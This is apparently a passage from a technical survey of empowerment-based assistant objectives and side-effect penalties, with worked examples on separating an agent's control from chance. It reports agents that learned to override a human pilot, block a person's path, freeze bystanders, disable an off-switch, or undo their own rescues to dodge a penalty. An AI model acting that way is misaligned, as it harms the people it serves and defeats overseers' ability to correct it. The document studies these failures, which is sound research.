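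Luck can also enter through the assumption that the agent pursues its reward perfectly. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy chooses the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the player has the power to win. If the draw comes after the purchase, POWER averages over the possible draws, so the win counts only as a small chance. If the winning number is already fixed but secret, the best policy buys that ticket, and the win counts as certain.

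Their solution is to replace the perfect policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions and five final states, but two of those states can each be reached by only one action. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about its actions chooses at random and expects a reward of 1/2. After some exploration, it knows how to reach the three easy states and can expect 3/4. Only an agent that has also found the two rare actions can choose among all five states and expect 5/6. The standard definition assigns 5/6 from the start.

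## Agents that assist people by widening their options

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants can try to widen her options. But if its score doesn't distinguish her control from chance, it may make her surroundings more random and count that as help. Researchers have built several such assistants since 2020 and tested most of them on simulated people, though two studies recruited real people.

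### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues took an ordinary reward, such as one for avoiding collisions, and added a score for the person's options, multiplied by a weight c. In their first test, a simulated person walked towards a goal on a grid, but heavy blocks surrounded her. The assistant could move the blocks and see where she was, but it didn't know her goal. Other assistants tried to infer the goal from her steps. Each assistant had 100 trials, and a trial failed if she hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

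| Assistant | Person in a corner, two blocks | Person in the centre, four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
| Infers one of two goals, true goal included | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers one of two goals, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers a goal from among all cells | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |

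Inferring the goal was faster when it worked. When it failed, the assistant had put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so it never moved the block. The proxy occasionally blocked the goal too.

If moves on the grid are reliable, chance can't inflate a measure of control that counts end states. But Du and colleagues' count included the blocks' positions as well as the person's. The person couldn't move the blocks, so part of the score measured the assistant's options rather than hers.

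The second test used a computer game, Lunar Lander, in which a pilot fires a main engine and side thrusters to land between two flags. A trained copilot could replace the pilot's inputs. It saw the lander's state and the pilot's last 20 inputs, but not the landing site. One copilot earned rewards only for playing the game well, while the other also earned a reward of 0.001 times the variance proxy.

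With simulated pilots, the benefit depended on what was wrong with the pilot. A pilot that chose the wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of games when flying alone, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the proxy copilot. The two copilots did about equally well with a pilot that usually repeated its last action.

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the proxy copilot. They also agreed more strongly that the proxy copilot made parts of the task easier. They reported more control over the lander with it, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the proxy copilot steadied the lander but gave them somewhat less control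 of the side thrusters.

When Du and colleagues set the weight c too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which prevented her from landing.

This failure can be explained without chance. A lander in the air can still go to many places and one on the ground can't, so even an exact measure of its options would favour staying up. The proxy adds a second problem, because it measures where the lander could go regardless of who steers it, so ignoring the pilot doesn't lower the copilot's score. If the score were instead the capacity of the channel from the pilot's inputs to the lander's position, given how the copilot responds to them, ignoring her would reduce it to zero. A copilot that maximised this capacity would let her steer, but it would still have a reason to keep her from landing.

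Du and colleagues' warning about noise that varies between states concerns a different failure, and their experiments didn't test for it.

### Doors, dead ends and apples

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator. They first trained a "leader" to pursue a goal, then froze its behaviour and trained a helper to give the leader more choice.

In the Door experiment, the leader wanted an apple on the far side of a door, which stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to stand on the switch if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choice. With a short horizon and a low weight on the future, it did nothing useful.

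In the Dead End experiment, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage, so the leader needed only a clear path. A helper with a long horizon and a high weight on the future kept out of the way. A helper with the same weight but a short horizon stood in the entrance and blocked the leader from the apple, because the leader could reach fewer cells from inside the passage than from the open.

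Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The agent opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the passage clear at horizons of 1 and 2, so it passed both tests only at a horizon of 2.

The blocking is an observed failure, but confusing chance with control didn't cause it. The helper behaved the same way whether its objective counted reachable states or measured their entropy. In a deterministic grid, capacity is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so a helper that maximised capacity over the same short horizon would have had the same reason to block the passage.

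Experiments in two larger games used immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action. In the foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice eventually earned the leader about as much as a helper rewarded directly for apples. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55 per cent of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19 per cent with a partner that moved at random.

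In Tag, three pursuers chased the leader and three helpers protected it. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were rewarded for increasing the leader's immediate choice than when they shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that immediate choice worked better because it gives feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it.

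They also tried a task without movement, in which a helper distributed three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the kinds. When the helper distributed resources at random, about 34 per cent of attempts to consume something failed. When it used the choice scores, between 7 and 8 per cent failed, about the same as for a helper that knew what the consumers wanted.

Immediate choice excludes randomness in the environment but, as in the switch room, counts the leader's indecision as choice. In the foraging and Tag games, the helper's training used the leader's action probabilities directly, so those results don't show that a helper could learn them by watching.

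### What conditioning on the helper's actions removes

Franzmeyer and colleagues use H(S′ | B) as the score, where B is the helper's actions, so that the helper gains nothing by moving at random. In practice, they calculate the score as if the helper stayed in place for the whole horizon.

If L stands for the leader's actions, this score splits into control and chance just as entropic choice did:

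H(S′ | B) = I(L; S′ | B) + H(S′ | L, B).

The last term, the uncertainty that remains when both agents' actions are known, comes from the environment.

Suppose a helper tosses a coin to choose which of two corners to stand in, a person walks to one of four places, and the wind turns a weathervane to one of eight directions. If all combinations are equally likely, the joint state has 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits of entropy. Conditioning on the helper's action removes 1 bit, but 3 of the remaining 5 come from the weathervane.

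Scoring only the person's own position would remove the weathervane as well. It wouldn't help if the wind moved the person herself.

### A helper with a windbreak

Suppose eight cells lie in a line, one metre apart, and the wind blows a person into one of them at random, whatever she does. A helper can put up a windbreak that lets the person walk to any of the middle four cells but stops her from reaching the others. A half-height windbreak stops half of the gusts, and the rest scatter her over all eight cells as before. The table assumes that she tries to reach each of the middle four cells equally often, except in its last row. There, she is equally likely to want any of the eight cells, and she heads for the one she wants if she can reach it.

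| | No windbreak | Half height | Full height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells she might end up in | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Entropy of her position | 3 bits | 2.81 bits | 2 bits |
| Variance of her position | 5.25 m² | 3.25 m² | 1.25 m² |
| Capacity | 0 bits | 0.59 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching the cell she wants | 12.5% | 31% | 50% |

A helper that maximises the entropy or variance of a person's position leaves her in the wind, and has a reason to take down a windbreak that somebody else has put up. A helper that maximises capacity raises the windbreak to its full height, which also gives her the best chance of getting where she wants to go.

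Immediate choice can also mislead the helper here, even though its formula doesn't include the wind. Suppose she strongly prefers one of the middle cells. In the wind, all her actions are equally good, so she picks among them at random and her immediate choice is highest. Behind the windbreak, she nearly always heads for the cell she wants, so her immediate choice falls, as it did for the person who valued only switch 3. A helper that maximizes immediate choice would therefore leave her in the wind, where it makes no difference which action she picks.

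These failures follow from the formulas, but neither Du and colleagues nor Franzmeyer and colleagues observed them. Their helpers never had to choose between giving someone more control and exposing that person to more noise, so their successes are weak evidence of how they would behave if they faced that choice.

### Learning a person's influence from experience

Franzmeyer and colleagues left out the subtraction that would remove the effect of chance because they thought it required a simulator. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues estimate the result of that subtraction without a simulator, but their assistant has to see the person's actions.

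Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state, given how she and the assistant actually behave. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The assistant tries to maximise the discounted sum of effective empowerment over time.

Two predictors, trained by the contrastive method, supply the estimate. Both judge how likely a given future state is from the current state and the assistant's action, but only the first also uses the person's action. The difference between their outputs estimates

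log [P(future state | state, assistant's action, person's action) / P(future state | state, assistant's action)],

up to a constant, and the assistant receives it as a reward.

Suppose a person uses the four cells equally often. Behind the full windbreak, she reaches a given cell with probability 1 if she heads for it and 1/4 on average, so the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the wind, both probabilities are 1/8 and the reward is 0. An assistant that estimates the reward accurately would therefore put up the windbreak. But if she always walks to the same cell, both probabilities are 1 behind the windbreak, and the reward is 0 there too. The assistant then has no reason to put it up, even though she needs it to reach her cell.

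Effective empowerment also treats a person's own later choices as noise. If she can easily retrace her steps, her first step is a poor predictor of where she will be ten steps later, even though she decides every step herself. The sum over time includes some of the effect of her later decisions, but it counts only the difference each decision makes on its own.

Myers and colleagues prove a link to what a person gets out of the assistance. Let E be the discounted sum of effective empowerment and J her reward averaged over her possible goals. If the horizon is long enough, then

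√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where β measures how consistently she takes better actions, and e ≈ 2.72. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that her goals are spread evenly over all states and that some way of acting makes every state reachable. The toggle board described earlier falls outside the theorem, because nobody there wants any particular arrangement of toggles. And since the theorem gives only a lower bound, an assistant that increases E doesn't necessarily increase J.

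In Du and colleagues' block world, the new method and the variance proxy ended up performing about equally well with two blocks, though the new method learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method did much better, and the proxy did worse than an assistant that moved at random. A harder test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained by imitation played the part of the person, and the table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

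| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring her reward | Variance proxy | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the second kitchen, the helper learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

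Myers and colleagues attribute the proxy's poor scores to the difficulty of applying it to large, complicated states. They didn't vary the noise to test whether it lowered the scores.

They name two risks that would remain even with a perfect estimate. If the assistant can limit what it observes, it may be able to raise its score without helping anyone. A person may also want something that reduces her options. For example, a couple who have a child can no longer travel as freely, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one. The hovering copilot was an observed case of this conflict.

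### Finishing the predictable part of a program

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis and colleagues take a different approach to assistants that suggest code. Programmers complain that these assistants often keep writing past the point where a suggestion is useful, leaving the programmer to undo decisions she didn't make. Ellis and colleagues train the assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a choice.

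The training examples are finished programs, each cut at a random point. A language model estimates the probability of the text after the cut, and the assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability exceeds 2^(−η), where η is a chosen threshold. With η = 0.32, this limit is about 0.80. If the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4, the first three together have a probability of 0.90 and all four have 0.36, so the assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

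The link to empowerment is an inequality. The mutual information between the programmer's next token T and the later text F is

I(T; F) = H(T) − H(T | F) ≤ H(T).

If the next token is easy to predict, H(T) is small, so the programmer loses little influence when the assistant writes it. But a large H(T) doesn't mean the programmer loses much influence, because a token can be hard to predict without mattering.

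Suppose a programmer is about to name a variable and eight names are equally likely, so H(T) is 3 bits. If the outcome is the text of the program, she controls 3 bits, because the name stays in the text. If the outcome is what the program does when it runs, the name makes no difference and she controls 0 bits. The method would stop before the name in both cases. It would also stop before a typing mistake or a coin toss that somebody had written into the training text.

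The estimate can also rise because the language model isn't given the problem that the program is meant to solve, so a step that is obvious to the programmer may look like a free choice.

This confusion does less harm than leaving someone in the wind. The assistant stops too early, and the programmer has to type a name she might have gladly accepted. The training does not reward the assistant for making her text less predictable.

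The training data consisted of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, each with one attempted solution. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote these solutions, which stood in for human text. Ellis and colleagues trained three small assistants and tested them on 554 new problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer.

As the programmer, Gemma solved 17.6 per cent of the problems with help from an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 7.0 per cent with the best alternative based on the same model. With Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer, the figures were 28.2 and 17.0 per cent. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, because assistants that learned to write exactly ten tokens did worse.

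Eighteen people then tried an assistant with η = 4, which cuts suggestions off at a probability of 1/16, and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person first spent 25 minutes on a problem alone, then used the two assistants in random order, spending 15 minutes on the same problem with each.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
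| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People also rated the trained assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61 per cent of the time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trained assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, which may explain much of the preference. The study doesn't separate the value of stopping at a decision from the value of interrupting less. Ellis and colleagues note that real software often differs considerably from contest problems, and that an assistant for it may need a better estimate of what is predictable.

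### Other people as noise

For an assistant that serves one person, everybody else is part of the environment, and their movements can look random. In Salge and colleagues' simulation, an agent protected its own empowerment by avoiding an unpredictable neighbour. An assistant that can act on the neighbour could also remove the randomness by making the neighbour predictable.

Suppose a user in a hall can head for the left room or the right one. A wandering bystander blocks her half the time, and she then stays in the hall. The assistant can hold the bystander still in a far corner, but if left alone, the bystander could choose between two places himself.

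| | Bystander free to move | Bystander held still |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the user's position | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| User's capacity | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Bystander's capacity | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An assistant that maximises the user's capacity holds the bystander still, because its objective includes her gain but not his loss. An assistant that maximises the entropy of her position leaves him free to move, but only because his movement makes her position harder to predict. If he stood still by choice, it would have an incentive to make him wander. Subtracting chance from the user's score therefore removes the reward for randomness but, in this case, gives the assistant an incentive to harm someone else.

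In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues tested how assistants affect bystanders. They generated small grids at random, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes that could block the way. They trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that moved at random.

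| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure is the share of 100 layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with a standard error of 2 to 5 percentage points. Any loss of empowerment counts, however small, so an assistant that raised and lowered the bystander's empowerment equally often would score about 50 per cent. The figures in the first two rows are therefore weak evidence of a tendency to disempower, while 96 per cent is strong evidence.

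With the goal-inferring assistant, adding the power to freeze the bystander for three steps raised the rate from 58 to 96 per cent. With the empowerment-maximising assistant, the rate fell from 31 to 27 per cent. This drop is within the sampling error, but there was no sign of the increase that the example of the hall suggests.

Yang and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain the contrast. The goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezing him removes the noise. The other assistant estimates the user's empowerment from imagined runs in which the bystander moves at random, so the estimate already accounts for his movement and the assistant has less reason to stop him.

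Whether this is right depends on how the imagined runs treat a frozen bystander. Freezing him can't raise the user's score if the runs keep him moving at random anyway, but it should raise her score if they hold him still and he would otherwise have been in her way. The result therefore doesn't show that maximising capacity is safe for bystanders. An assistant with a more accurate model of other people could have a stronger incentive to freeze them.

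The estimate differs from capacity in other ways too. It measures the information between the user's first move and her position three steps later, with all her moves chosen uniformly at random. The assistant also moves at random in the imagined runs, so the estimate reflects a passage the assistant has already blocked but not one it is about to block.

Yang and colleagues also saw several kinds of harm that didn't involve freezing in the layouts where bystanders lost the most. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run when it maximised the user's empowerment, but not when it inferred the user's goal. An assistant that could also pull boxes narrowed the path through the grid and stood in the gap. In another layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant left him there because freeing him would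 not help the user.

One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the hall example, the sum is 1.5 bits if the bystander is free and 1 bit if he isn't, so the assistant leaves him alone. Yang and colleagues tried a sum of this kind in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached her goals less often.

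A plain sum still lets a large gain for one person outweigh another's loss of everything. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines people's individual power I₁, I₂, … in a way that prevents this:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ Iₕ),

where the sum runs over everyone affected, and a larger ξ (xi) gives more weight to those with the least power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. Then P = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If the assistant reduces one of them to 0 bits, P is below 0 however much power the other gains, so it never pays to freeze a bystander completely.

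This requires a model of what each person could want and how she would pursue it. Yang and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about their own sum, which requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take. On a busy street, the assistant would have to estimate those actions for strangers it has just seen, and it would again treat any bystander it overlooked as noise.

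## Agents penalised for their side effects: separating the agent's impact from chance

A robot told to cross a room may knock over a vase on the way, because nobody told it that vases matter. Its designers can't list everything it should leave alone, but they can add an impact penalty, which lowers the robot's reward when it changes which states or goals remain reachable, relative to a baseline. The robot has its own task, and the penalty only limits how it does it. Chance causes a different problem here than it did for assistants. The agent may be penalised for accidents it had no part in, which can give it a reason to prevent them.

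### Two penalties

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

reward − β d(s; b).

The agent is now in state s, b is the baseline state, and β sets the size of the penalty. To define d, they first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum runs over its policies. If γ is 1, this is the highest probability with which it can ever get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

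d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| states y.

Suppose γ is 1 and a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, which gives four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the second broken, so the penalty is 2/4. If it breaks both, the penalty is 3/4. Some earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so they gave the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

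Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected discounted reward, under the i-th function, of an agent that takes action a in state s and then pursues that function perfectly. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

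and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ penalty(s, a) / scale(s), with scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

POWER also averages attainable reward over many reward functions, but it gives a single total, in which a gain for one function can cancel a loss for another. The penalty compares attainable reward for each function separately. It also penalises gains, because an agent that expects somebody to switch it off could achieve more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise that.

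The auxiliary functions do not have to be related to what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and in one test, five were enough to keep the agent from wedging a crate into a corner.

### Which baseline

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action.

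Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show the problem with the starting-state baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal elsewhere. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the states that contain it are unreachable. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility penalise the agent for this loss, and the trained agents took the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline they left it alone, since the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. Krakovna calls the unwanted behaviour interference. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), she traced it to penalties that don't distinguish the agent's effects from other events, and said that using empowerment as an impact measure would have the same problem.

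The inaction baseline also fails by encouraging the agent to undo what it was rewarded for, which is called offsetting. In a second world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise have carried it to destruction. It collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase was broken in the baseline and the agent was penalised for every step in which it was intact.

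Turner and colleagues ran five tests of this kind. In them, the agent should not wedge a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
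| Attainable utility, starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Attainable utility, inaction | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The agent without a penalty let the pallet through, so it was the penalty that made the starting-state agent interfere.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling in the next baseline, so the agent is not penalised when the vase breaks. Both research groups therefore simulate the agent doing nothing from then on, once from the real state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures. Even so, an agent that opens its front door and lets in a wind that will break a vase is penalised for opening the door, even if it then closes the door.

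Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline permits useful offsetting, such as closing the door, while ruling out harmful offsetting. They add that doing nothing isn't always safe, for instance when the agent is driving a car. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts the stepwise baseline, because it penalises each action only once and never penalises doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as the usual baseline in research on side effects.

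### A coin breaks the vase

The sushi always reaches the customer if nobody touches it, so an agent that does nothing ends up in exactly its baseline state and its penalty is zero. When the outcome depends on chance, an agent that does nothing may end up in a different state from its baseline, and its penalty may not be zero.

The method that shows this most clearly comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. It rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out a later task, where every state is equally likely to be the goal of that task. To prevent interference, it adds an imaginary reference agent that starts the later task from the baseline state. The real agent is rewarded only once both have reached the goal, so each task is worth

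E[γ^max(N, N′)],

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps the two agents need. If the baseline has made a task impossible, the real agent gains nothing by keeping it possible.

In the sushi world, the agent interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never with it. When a neural network estimated the values, the reference agent reduced the rate from 0.64 to 0.05. It made no difference to the number of side effects in the other test worlds. Krakovna and colleagues formally define an auxiliary reward as creating an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments.

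Suppose instead that a fair coin toss decides whether a vase falls off its shelf and breaks. The penalty is 1 if the vase is broken in reality but intact in the baseline, and 0 otherwise. (Averaging over the two states, as relative reachability does, would halve every figure.) If the agent does nothing, and reality and the baseline use separate tosses, the probability that only the real vase breaks is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the expected penalty is 1/4. If they share one toss, either both vases break or neither does, so the penalty is 0. The table extends this calculation, which is not from the papers, to two other actions.

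| The agent | Separate coins | One shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 1/4 | 0 |
| holds the vase steady | 0 | 0 |
| breaks the vase | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With separate coins, the agent does better by holding the vase steady than by leaving it alone, so the penalty again encourages interference. If the penalty counted gains as well as losses, every figure in the middle column would be 1/2, and the penalty for standing still would be the same as for smashing the vase.

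The future-task algorithm, as published, draws the two agents' next states separately. In this example, a task that needs the vase therefore gives a reward only if both vases survive. Holding the real vase steady raises the probability of this from 1/4 to 1/2 compared with doing nothing, so the proof doesn't extend to random environments.

Krakovna and colleagues discuss this limit in an appendix. They imagine a person who may walk into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other nine. They conclude that one should compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion. In a simulator, this means running the baseline with the same random seed. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

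The stepwise baseline reduces the problem because both branches start from the agent's actual previous state. They therefore share the outcomes of all earlier random events and can differ by chance only in the latest step and in the simulated future.

### Why the probabilities don't say how to share a coin

Sharing the coin flip is simple when the agent did nothing, because the real and baseline actions are then the same, and the same action with the same flip gives the same result. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) therefore gives the observed result a probability of 1 in this case.

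The difficulty begins when the agent acts. Suppose the vase breaks half the time if the agent walks past the shelf, and half the time if it stays where it is. Three different mechanisms would produce these figures:

- A gust of wind breaks the vase or spares it, whatever the agent does. Walking past never costs anybody a vase.
- The floor shakes when the agent walks, and a cat jumps on the shelf when it doesn't, and the two have nothing to do with each other. With probability 1/4, the vase breaks when it would otherwise have survived.
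- A ball is rolling towards one end of the shelf or the other, and the agent's step sends it to the opposite end. The vase breaks exactly when it would otherwise have survived, as with the lever that turns over an unseen coin. The probability of a loss is 1/2.

All three have the same transition probabilities, so, as with the lever, nobody could tell them apart by repeating the experiment unless they also observed the wind or the ball. In general, if the vase breaks with probability p when the agent acts and q in the baseline, the probability of a loss lies between max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q).

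*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) makes the same point with four possible next states. Each state gets a segment of the line from 0 to 1 whose length is its probability, and a random number picks the state whose segment it lands in. The order of the segments does not affect the probabilities, but if the number picked state 2, a different action would have led to state 3 under one order and to state 4 under another.

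The paper proposes the Gumbel-max model, a standard choice. It draws a random score for each possible next state, adds the logarithm of that state's probability, and picks the state with the highest total. Using the same scores for both actions gives a definite answer, but the model is an assumption. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a three-state example in which the observed transition provides no evidence about which of two others was more likely, yet the model raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. That paper calculates bounds instead, and its 2026 successor also allows for uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

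Bounds may not help much in setting a penalty. For the walk past the shelf, they are 0 and 1/2. A designer who uses the lower bound does not penalise the agent for walking past, even if it does deflect the ball, while one who uses the upper bound penalises walking past as much as smashing the vase on purpose. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) uses the term "maximal coupling" for a way of sharing randomness that makes two outcomes agree as often as possible. In this example, using a maximal coupling amounts to choosing the lower bound.

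### Swapping a sure thing for a gamble

Attainable utility preservation avoids these questions. Qᵢ(s, a) is an average over the possible random outcomes, so the transition probabilities are enough to calculate it. When the agent does nothing, the penalty compares this value with itself, so it is 0 however random the world is.

But a penalty based on expected values can miss added risk. Suppose an agent that does nothing can earn 0.5 for certain under some auxiliary function, and one of its actions replaces this with an equal chance of 0 or 1. The expected value is 0.5 either way, so the penalty is |0.5 − 0.5| = 0. A penalty on realised losses would compare each outcome with 0.5 before averaging. The agent loses 0.5 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is 0.25. This calculation doesn't depend on whether both cases use the same coin flip, because the outcome of doing nothing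 is certain.

Using more auxiliary functions doesn't necessarily reveal the gamble. If one fair coin toss either doubles the reward the agent could earn under all thirty functions or reduces it to zero, every expected value stays the same.

A defender of the method can reply that nothing is lost if the expected value stays the same. Turner and colleagues want to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct reward function, and a designer who judges outcomes by expected reward is indifferent between the sure 0.5 and the gamble. A gamble would also rarely leave every expected value unchanged. An action that breaks a machine half the time, and gains nothing the other half, is penalised half as much as one that always breaks it.

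This reply is less reassuring about rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the agent unable to get any reward under any auxiliary function, and otherwise has no effect. Each expected value falls by 1 per cent, so the penalty divided by the scale is 0.01. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, this takes 0.0067 off the agent's reward, compared with the 1 it gets for completing its task. A designer who wants more caution than that has to add it separately. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) proves a related result, that two actions can have the same expected utility but different expected harm, depending on the causal model.

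### Averaging first or comparing first

The vase and the gamble need averaging and comparing to be done in opposite orders. Averaging before comparing gives the right answer when the randomness would have been present anyway, but it misses risks that the agent has introduced. The reverse order detects those risks, but it requires a rule for sharing randomness and penalises effects that nobody could have foreseen.

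Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an example of such an effect. On the morning of a very close election, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots rather than biscuits. Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think this should count as low impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung such an election. They therefore compare probabilities:

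penalty = max |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|.

V lists the values of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and the maximum is taken over all possible lists. To give the "off" case some probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it.

This formula averages over chance but keeps the whole distribution, so it does penalise the gamble. If V includes the auxiliary value, the probability that this value is exactly 0.5 falls from 1 to 0, and the penalty is 1.

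Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities for a similar reason. In a chaotic environment, almost any movement eventually changes the weather, so comparing one course of events with another makes every action seem to have a large impact. The agent then either does nothing or, if the designer lowers the penalty enough to let it act, may cause real damage. As of 2021, they knew of no concrete method that used their idea. *Low impact agency* (2023) similarly proposes that an agent consider only the impact that its world model can predict.

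Whether an outcome is predictable depends on what the agent can see. Suppose a coin lies in a box, with heads worth 1 and tails worth 0, and the agent turns the coin over. The table gives the expected loss in this case and the two earlier ones. The figures follow from the definitions and are not taken from the papers.

| | Average, then compare | Compare, then average: separate coins | Compare, then average: shared coin |
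|---|---|---|---|
| A coin breaks the vase, agent does nothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Agent swaps 0.5 for a gamble | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Agent turns over a coin it can't see | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Agent looks at the coin, then turns it over | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin ends up the same way in the last two rows. In the third row, the agent is in the same position as the AI that served the apricots. In the fourth, it knows whenever the coin shows heads that it is destroying something valuable. Taking the average first distinguishes the two cases, as long as the average covers only what the agent doesn't know when it acts. The attainable utility penalty meets this condition if the current state includes everything the agent can see, because the penalty is calculated afresh from that state at each step.

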